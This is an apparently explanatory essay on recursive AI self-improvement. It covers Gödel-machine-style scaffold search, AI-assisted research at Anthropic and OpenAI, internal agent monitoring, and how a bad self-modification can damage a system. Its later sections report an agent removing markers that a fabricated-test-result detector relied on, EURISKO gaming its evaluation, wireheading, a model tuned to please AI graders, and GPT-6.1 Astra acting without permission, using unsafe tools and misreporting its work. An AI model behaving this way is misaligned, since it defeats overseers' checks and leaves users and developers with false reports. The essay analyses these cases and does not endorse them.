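The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), from a group at KAUST that includes Schmidhuber, scores each version by how well it and all its descendants perform, because the best coder may not produce the best descendants. Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks, but its descendants solve only 60 of 300. Version B solves 24 of 60, and its descendants solve 156 of 300. In total, A's family solves 25% of its tasks and B's family solves 50%, so HGM would usually build on B, even though A is the better coder.

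*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes how HGM makes the choice. For each version, HGM draws a random number from a range centred on roughly its family's success rate, then picks the version with the highest draw. The range is wide for a family with few results, so a little-tested family can still be picked. HGM also tests versions one task at a time instead of giving each a fixed batch. HGM creates a new version only when *N*^*α* is at least the number of existing versions, where *N* is the number of tests so far and *α* is a setting between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0.5, 100 tests allow about ten versions and 400 about twenty.

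*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem connecting HGM to the original Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of this family measure could simulate the proof-based machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already made and tested, so the original machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its tools and working methods, but the procedure that turns a failure into a feature request stays outside its code. Another successor, Hyperagents, puts the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes modifications into one editable program, as Xie (2026) explains in *Dalek*. Such a program could, for instance, start examining five failures before each change instead of one. This is closer to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, but a bad edit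 can also damage the procedure that would have repaired it.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) keeps HGM's way of choosing parents and gives the editor more evidence. The earlier systems usually base a change on one failed attempt, although the archive contains hundreds. MGM can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from different lines of descent. If one agent repaired a fault after running the project's tests and another failed without running them, the comparison suggests what the second agent lacks. MGM then has the second agent write its own version of the missing behaviour instead of copying the first agent's code.

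Liu and colleagues support this with a simple model. An agent has *L* features, *d* of them faulty, and each task needs *k* features to work. The chance that the agent solves a task is:

((*L* − *d*) / *L*)^*k*

With 20 features, four of them faulty, and tasks that need three features each, the agent solves about 51% of tasks. Repairing one fault raises this to 61%. The hard part is finding the fault, because any of the three features a failed task needs could have caused the failure. If a second failed task has the same cause and shares only one feature with the first, that feature is the faulty one.

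The argument depends on the two failures having the same cause. If they don't, an editor who relies on the comparison will focus on a feature that may work well. The paper's simulations don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose in advance how much a comparison raises the chance of a successful repair.

The results with real agents are better evidence. MGM raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the model's scaffold. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%. Liu and colleagues also report that MGM's gains transferred to unfamiliar benchmarks better than those of earlier systems.

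### Improvement without task scores

HGM and MGM still need hundreds of task attempts to guide the search. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent could improve its scaffold without any such attempts. Their system, ELITE, dates from November 2026.

In each generation, the agent reads its own code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements. It implements each one in a separate copy of the same parent. Simple scripts check that each copy runs and still has the parts an agent needs. The language model then reads the working copies and identifies which changes fit together, which do the same job and which conflict. It writes the compatible changes into a single new version. If this version fails a stricter set of checks, the system keeps the parent instead.

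In one generation, for example, one copy could read a command's complete output and another reported whether the command had succeeded. ELITE combined the two features. Selecting only the better copy would have lost one of them.

The researchers started ELITE, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and HGM from the same agent and compared them. DGM and HGM guided their searches with scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder version of SWE-bench. None of the systems used the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, or from Polyglot. The table shows averages over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

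| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 hours | $8 |

DGM and HGM gained more than 26 points on the 60 tasks that guided them and almost nothing on the others, so much of what they found was probably specific to those 60. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the gains from both partly transferred, but ELITE again scored highest on the two unused benchmarks. The Qwen results for DGM and HGM come from a single run each.

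A variant of ELITE supports the same explanation. It tested the seven copies in each generation on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one instead of combining them. It scored the highest of all on SWE-bench Pro (91.7%) but did worse than ordinary ELITE on SWE-bench Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%). The researchers ran this variant only once.

ELITE's evaluator has two parts. The scripts reject broken code, and the language model judges which changes are worth combining. Without the scripts, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, more than ten points below the starting agent. Checks that only test whether the code works can therefore determine whether the agent improves or gets worse.

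Technical checks are not always enough. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna's edits to its own scaffold passed them and still made the agent much worse. ELITE's new versions were sometimes worse too. In one run that Ren and colleagues later analysed, the first accepted change raised the SWE-bench Pro score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only five points in total, and two of them were setbacks that the system could not detect.

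### The same budget spent on more answers

An improved scaffold should also be compared with the simplest other use of the same computing power, letting the original agent try each task several times. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of automatic scaffold improvement had generally left out this comparison. Many had also reported final scores on the same tasks that guided the search.

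The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each method got five attempts per task. The scaffold-improvement method was Agentic Harness Engineering, in which an agent reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the scaffold used for all the tasks. In one setting the agents had only their own judgment to go by, and in the other they could see from test results whether an attempt had succeeded. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

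| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts, then choose one | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Revise the same answer repeatedly | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Improve one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Adapt the scaffold to each task separately | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Five separate attempts had the best average in both settings. Without tests, the improved scaffold was slightly worse than the original, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. When the researchers counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, improving one scaffold solved 79.0% of tasks, compared with 82.0% for separate attempts and 87.1% for repeated revision.

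The comparison may seem unfair to scaffold improvement. Extra attempts use more computing power on every new task, whereas developers need to develop a better scaffold only once and can then use it on thousands of tasks. The sampling method also benefits from having tests that identify the right answer, which are often unavailable for new problems.

Wang and colleagues therefore also checked whether the improved scaffolds helped with new tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search and ten to choose the best scaffold, then tested it on the remaining 34. The original and improved scaffolds both averaged 63.2%, so the search had found nothing that developers could usefully reuse.

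*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports a similar problem with scaffolds for competition mathematics. It compares two evolutionary methods with a language model that wrote 50 scaffolds independently. With every method, the chosen scaffold's accuracy was more than 10% lower on new problems than on those used to choose it, probably in part because the search had picked a scaffold that scored well by luck.

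These results do not directly refute the findings on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which ran for 80 iterations with an archive and improved its score on a benchmark it had never used. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with repeated sampling. By their estimate, testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so $22,000 would have paid for about 19 attempts at each of the 200 tasks. Some of the gain may also have come from sampling within the scaffold, since one feature the search found was making several attempts and choosing the best.

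Scaffold improvement worked much better in unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues used ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself and is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with people. With the same number of moves, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, tools and instructions as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2 overall, and from 11.8 to 100 in one game. The agents wrote tools for jobs such as comparing one screen with the next. But each scaffold was adapted to a single game, so these gains do not show that the agents became better at games in general.

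Wang and colleagues suggest that a better scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command tool and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. The Darwin Gödel Machine had much more room for improvement in 2025, when its starting agent solved only a fifth of its tasks and its editing tool could change a line only by overwriting the whole file.

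## AI doing research inside AI companies, 2025–2026

Companies that make language models now use each model for much of the work on the next one, so a company and its models form a self-improvement loop. This loop changes the language model itself, which stayed fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors. The models write code, run experiments and suggest fixes. Automatic tests, other models and people check the results, and the company uses what passes to train the next model. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop summary from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models this way before releasing them to the public.

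More parts of the system change in this loop than in any of the earlier cases. A new model has new weights, and its developers may also have changed the scaffold, training data, training code and tests. Human direction is the main thing that has stayed fixed. OpenAI states in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

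Anthropic's staff built the first Claude between 2021 and 2023 without help from AI. They then started copying short pieces of code from chatbots. In 2025 agents began to edit whole files, and by 2026 they could run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

### Code and the people who count it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account of this change. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

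Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive. The post's reason was that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth very little.

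Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code output implies. He notes that other work can limit how much code people produce. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half planning experiments and reading results, and every project needs the same amount of each. If coding became instant, each project would take half as long, so the researcher would finish twice as many projects but write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that each project now contains more code, or that the other half of the work has sped up too. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model's assumptions.

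Asking people how much faster they work avoids counting lines of code, but their answers may be wrong. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

A 2025 randomised trial by METR shows how far off such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Mythos Preview, so the slowdown itself is out of date. Results from METR's follow-up study suggested a speed-up, but many programmers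 no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they most wanted it for. The people and tasks that benefit most from AI therefore tend to drop out of the experiment.

Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that its models posed little risk of dangerously speeding up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey gave little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed.

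Some of the extra capacity goes to work that no one would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. No one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable but did not free four years of an engineer's time for research.

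### Experiments with a fixed goal

Claude does best when someone else has chosen the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

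In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the training code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic warns against reading this result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code is. By comparison, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's actual training time by 1%. The test is more useful for comparing models with each other and with people, because the starting code and the checks stay the same. It shows that the proposer in Anthropic's loop became far better at one well-defined part of the job within a year.

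A second experiment, also from April 2026, gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic set a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with each other. Anthropic scored the work by how much of a performance gap it closed:

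*share of gap closed = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80%, closing 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would mean 79.4%.

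The comparison is uneven because the agents worked far more hours than the two researchers could have in a week, but Anthropic could easily afford the extra hours at about $22 each. A more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. Scaffold searches had the same problem, raising scores on the tasks that guided them but hardly helping with others. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is much of the work when a question is new.

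### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a figure for how much of its AI research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure is one of three that Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes companies report. The other two are how well people oversee the AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

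Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is a level on a scale Anthropic used from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, tests a solution and puts it into use with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means it can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

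If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down and checks on it now and then, Claude is leading that work, even though the engineer chose the problem. So a figure of 26% could be accurate even if people chose every goal in the company.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries a risk.

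Shares of work can also mislead because AI changes what work a company does, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out. Suppose the staff completed 100 tasks a month last year and still complete the same 100, while Claude now leads another 35 that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude leads 26% of the total, but the original 100 tasks get done no faster. The 800 fixes may have been work of this sort. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss, but it measures how people use Claude, and only indirectly how much faster research goes.

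### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

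The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's introduction with figures from the same report cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) and the Russian site ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover broad areas of work and others cover single tasks.

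| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Low success rates matter more when one task depends on another. Suppose a project needs an agent to write serving code, launch a training run and then monitor it. If the three outcomes are independent, the agent completes all three unaided about 7% of the time (0.25 × 0.35 × 0.79). If a person repairs each failure, the project goes ahead and the agent still saves a good deal of time. OpenAI's researchers worked this way in the first half of the year. In the six months covered by the September report, people stepped in at least once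 in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Part of the rise since March may not be due to better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they stopped assigning tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The success rate could also understate the models' improvement, because people tend to give harder work to a more capable assistant.

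It is also hard to tell whether a task has succeeded. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and excluded cases where the classifier was uncertain. Anthropic similarly uses a Claude model to judge whether its coding sessions succeed. By that measure, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. If an AI judge tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the agent it evaluates, it will overlook those errors when judging the agent's work.

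OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest users used more than $23,000 worth. In an OpenAI survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. When asked separately how many of their team's people they would give up, the median answer was 40%.

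In a smaller survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The question closely follows a risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model rates "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", requires fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of progress taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for months. The survey suggests that the newest model gives about as much help as the "High" level describes, but it recorded researchers' preferences, so it has the same weakness as Anthropic's poll.

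### Who has the ideas

People still supply most of the direction. In OpenAI's September report, high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, although use of the agents had grown in every category of research work. The November report traced the origins of the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae reports that for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea, though models had helped to implement them.

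Some pretraining researchers who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

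These are recollections from a few researchers, who may find it hard to say where an idea came from after days of discussion. They are still the most direct evidence that a current model has helped shape its successor, rather than only implementing other people's plans. One of the researchers believed that people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

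Anthropic tried to measure such judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Claude saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, over the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

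The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so the test favoured the models. On another 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose badly at one moment in five, a model with success rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher's choice about 29% of the time overall (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). Such a model would be useful to consult but a poor substitute for the researcher's own judgment. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

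OpenAI's staff see similar limits. According to ixbt.com's account of the November report, they consider AI worse than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Poor judgment of data would matter a good deal if a model helped choose its successor's training data. Infobae adds that some researchers find that the agents lack "research taste" and have to review their output closely before using it at a larger scale. Anthropic also says that people still have better research taste, which includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

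The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz came to a similar view of GPT-6.2 Astra from reading other users' reactions. His *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The model also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. If so, scores could rise faster than the quality of the work at companies that rely on AI judges to measure their agents' success.

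### Who checks the work

As models write more code, people have less time to check each change. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Claude now checks every proposed change to the company's codebase for bugs and security flaws before it is accepted. In a test on past changes, this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past human engineers and caused earlier failures of claude.ai, the company's chatbot site.

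Checks on the agents' behaviour are mostly automatic too. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitoring system screens every action before an agent carries it out. It blocked over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

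The low blocking rate could mean either that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor misses much of it. Lenat reviewed EURISKO's rules each morning, but in this loop people no longer do most of the evaluation by reading code. They choose the goals and see a small sample of the results, while software and other models handle nearly everything in between.

### How fast the models improve

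None of these figures measures how quickly the models improve. An engineer may add eight times as much code, feel four times as productive and give agents tasks that they complete successfully half the time, while the company's models improve only slightly faster. Much of the extra code may have little value, and some of the remaining work may not have sped up at all.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, shows how this happens. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

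1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

One Anthropic employee described models as implementing, testing and evaluating ideas about ten times faster than before. If those steps used to take 60% of a project's time, the project now goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if they became a thousand times faster, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the remaining 40% would take as long as before. That remainder includes human thought and review, as well as waiting for experiments to run, which takes computing power however quickly an agent writes the code. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began tracking this in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone.

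METR made the most serious attempt to measure the overall effect. From August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic using internal data, staff interviews and benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, AI would account for about 8 of the extra 10.

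METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, but thought other causes besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also judged that the gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

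Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The estimate is still more credible than a company's figures about itself, because METR wasn't selling a model.

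Progress can also speed up for reasons largely unrelated to AI research assistants. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best scores on its index of model capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code at the time. So a new idea from people once sped up progress about as much as, by METR's estimate, everything that has changed since. METR's twofold figure is a further increase, however, because its comparison period mostly falls after April 2024.

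OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Using its own version of Epoch's index, OpenAI estimates that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to an ixbt.com article whose title begins *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*. Epoch estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the periods overlap and the two indexes differ slightly.

### Bootstrapping, or engineering with better tools?

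On one reading, this is ordinary engineering. People began the work, set every goal and decide what to release, and the AI helps as earlier tools did. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and those computers are not usually called self-improving. Searches such as AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch also fit this reading, since people choose what those systems optimise.

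Anthropic's early history supports this reading. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024, though chatbots could write short programs by 2023. It began to climb only in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. If crude models had been enough to start a loop of self-improvement, some sign of it should have appeared before 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed, but a large one probably would not have. People had to build several generations of models, using enormous amounts of data and computing power, before the models could help much in building the next generation.

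On the other reading, this is bootstrapping, close to what the four premises describe. The agents were far from reliable when researchers came to depend on them. In March 2026 they failed to complete more than three-quarters of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Researchers used them anyway because they could usually check the work and discard what was bad. No one had proved that any of the changes would make the next model better or preserve its goals. The resulting models then completed more of the tasks. This also resembles what Christiano expected in 2021.

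Whether this counts as a crude system improving itself depends on whether the system is the model or the company. Claude and GPT-6 can't yet choose, train and approve a successor without people, so a language model did not improve itself on its own. But if METR's estimate is roughly right, a company did use unreliable models to speed up its work on better ones. The company's speedup is more relevant to whether self-improvement can start before self-modification is reliable, because the process is already running without any guarantee that its most important parts are reliable.

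It is weaker evidence that a crude model could do the same without skilled people. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for EURISKO's victory at Traveller, and nobody has made a similar estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic argues that progress could speed up even if people still did some of the work. It says that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, and that ideas as big as the transformer come years apart. If people only chose the direction, each of them could steer much more work than before. But the company also reports far more new ideas and projects than its staff have time to pursue, so choosing among them has become a larger part of the job.

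## When a bad change ends the process and when it does not

The people and models at an AI company can discard most of the changes they try, as long as they discard the right ones. An invented example shows how accurate this selection has to be.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose 10% of a system's proposed changes raise its performance by 2%, 30% lower it by 2%, and the rest have no effect. If the system keeps every change, the average proposal lowers performance by 0.4% (0.1 × 2% − 0.3 × 2%). If it keeps only changes that pass a test, and the test passes 80% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones, the average proposal raises performance by 0.1% (0.8 × 0.1 × 2% − 0.1 × 0.3 × 2%), even though the proposals are no better.

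These small averages compound. The table shows where the same system would end up after 1,000 proposals if it started at 100 and each kind of change occurred exactly as often as expected.

| Good changes that pass | Bad changes that pass | Average effect of a proposal | Performance after 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no test) | 100% (no test) | −0.4% | 2 |
| 80% | 50% | −0.14% | 24 |
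| 80% | 26.7% | 0 | 97 |
| 80% | 10% | +0.1% | 266 |
| 80% | 0% | +0.16% | 488 |

The loop breaks even when about 27% of the bad changes pass. More generally, let *p* be the share of proposals that help and *g* the size of the average gain. Let *q* be the share that do harm and *h* the size of the average loss. If the evaluator passes a share *a* of the good changes and a share *b* of the bad ones, the loop gains on average when

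*apg* > *bqh*, or equivalently *a*/*b* > *qh*/*pg*

The right-hand side is the harm in the proposed changes per unit of benefit, which is 3 in the example. The left-hand side is how strongly the evaluator favours good changes over bad ones, which is 8. A language model that filters its own answers only needs *a* to be greater than *b*, because it has to produce some answer. A loop that changes itself always has the option of making no change, so the benefit of the good changes it keeps has to outweigh the harm of the bad ones.

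A low hit rate mostly slows the loop down. If helpful and harmful changes both become ten times rarer, the condition stays the same and the loop needs about ten times as many proposals for the same gain. If only the helpful ones become rarer, so that 1% help and 30% do harm, the evaluator has to be stricter and pass no more than 2.7% of the harmful changes. An exact evaluator passes none, so any hit rate above zero is enough if the developers can search for long enough. AutoML-Zero worked this way with good programs as rare as one in a trillion.

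If a loop's evaluator does not meet the condition, more proposals will not help. In the table's second row, the test passes good changes more often than bad ones, but each extra proposal still makes the system worse on average, so a faster proposer would make it decline sooner.

A test can reject most good changes and still let the loop improve. One that passes 8% of good changes and 1% of bad ones has the same ratio as the test in the example, so the loop improves at a tenth of the speed. The Gödel machine is stricter still. It accepts no bad changes if its axioms are true, but it can prove that a change is beneficial for very few of the good ones. AlphaZero dropped its test of new networks and still improved, because its training updates helped more than they harmed.

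Repeating a test helps only if its mistakes are due to chance. Suppose each change must pass the example's test twice. If the two results are independent, 64% of good changes and 1% of bad ones get through, and the ratio between these pass rates rises from 8 to 64. If the test misses the same bad changes every time because it doesn't cover them, the second run won't catch them either.

The inequality is about averages, which can hide the damage done by some changes. If one in 200 accepted changes permanently stops the loop, the loop will last for about 200 accepted changes, however large its earlier gains.

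### What a bad change can damage

Developers have three main defences. They can try each change on a copy and restore the old version if something goes wrong. They can use held-out tests, which play no part in choosing the changes. They can also prevent the system from editing some of the code. Each defence works better against some kinds of damage than others.

| What the change damages | Copies and restoring | Held-out tests | Protected code |
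|---|---|---|---|
| The program, which crashes | Repair it | Unnecessary | Can restart the old version |
| An ability that the usual test doesn't cover | Repair it once someone notices | Can reveal the loss | Little help |
| The ability to make further changes | Repair it, if something outside the system does the restoring | Reveal it if they include an editing task | Can keep basic editing tools intact |
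| The evaluator | Repair it once someone notices | Can reveal false scores | Prevents direct edits |
| The system's goals | Repair it once someone notices | Reveal some cases | Cannot protect goals that are stored in changing weights |

A crash is the least worrying result of a bad change. Nearly half of the new versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run failed its basic checks, but this wasted only the effort of making and briefly testing them. EURISKO was more vulnerable to crashes because it edited itself while it was running.

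Hidden losses are harder to repair. The Llama 2 model that graded its own answers became slightly worse at school maths while it improved overall, and only a separate maths test revealed this. By the time someone finds such a loss, the system may have built many later changes on top of it. If change 40 to a scaffold did the harm and someone discovers it after change 100, a programmer can often remove change 40 and keep the 60 later ones. But nobody can reliably subtract one old update from a network's weights, so the developers would have to go back to version 39 and repeat the later training.

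Restoring an earlier version also requires something that still works well enough to do it. For example, one improver in STOP returned every program unchanged, so it could never produce a better successor. A separate check could have detected this by giving the improver a program with an obvious fault, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine checked that each new version could still edit code.

Damage to the evaluator can make every later decision worse. In theoretical work that Yampolskiy surveys, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring describe a "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent accepts a harmful change to itself for a high enough reward. Yampolskiy also concludes that optimisers above a certain level of ability will "wirehead", or arrange to receive their reward directly instead of doing the work that should earn it. EURISKO's heuristic H59 shows that a system needs very little ability to game its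 evaluation. Protected code blocked that kind of edit in EURISKO, but it could not keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector for invented test results working, because the detector relied on markers that the agent could remove.

None of the eight cases clearly shows a system changing its own goals. The closest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set and at reporting what it had done. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

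This model would probably have passed a test that only counted completed tasks. OpenAI found the problem through its safety tests and cancelled the release while it looked for the cause. The case shows that an AI company's loop can produce a model that is more capable and less obedient, and that separate tests can detect this. The model's goals may not have changed, because a learned habit of persisting could produce the same behaviour.

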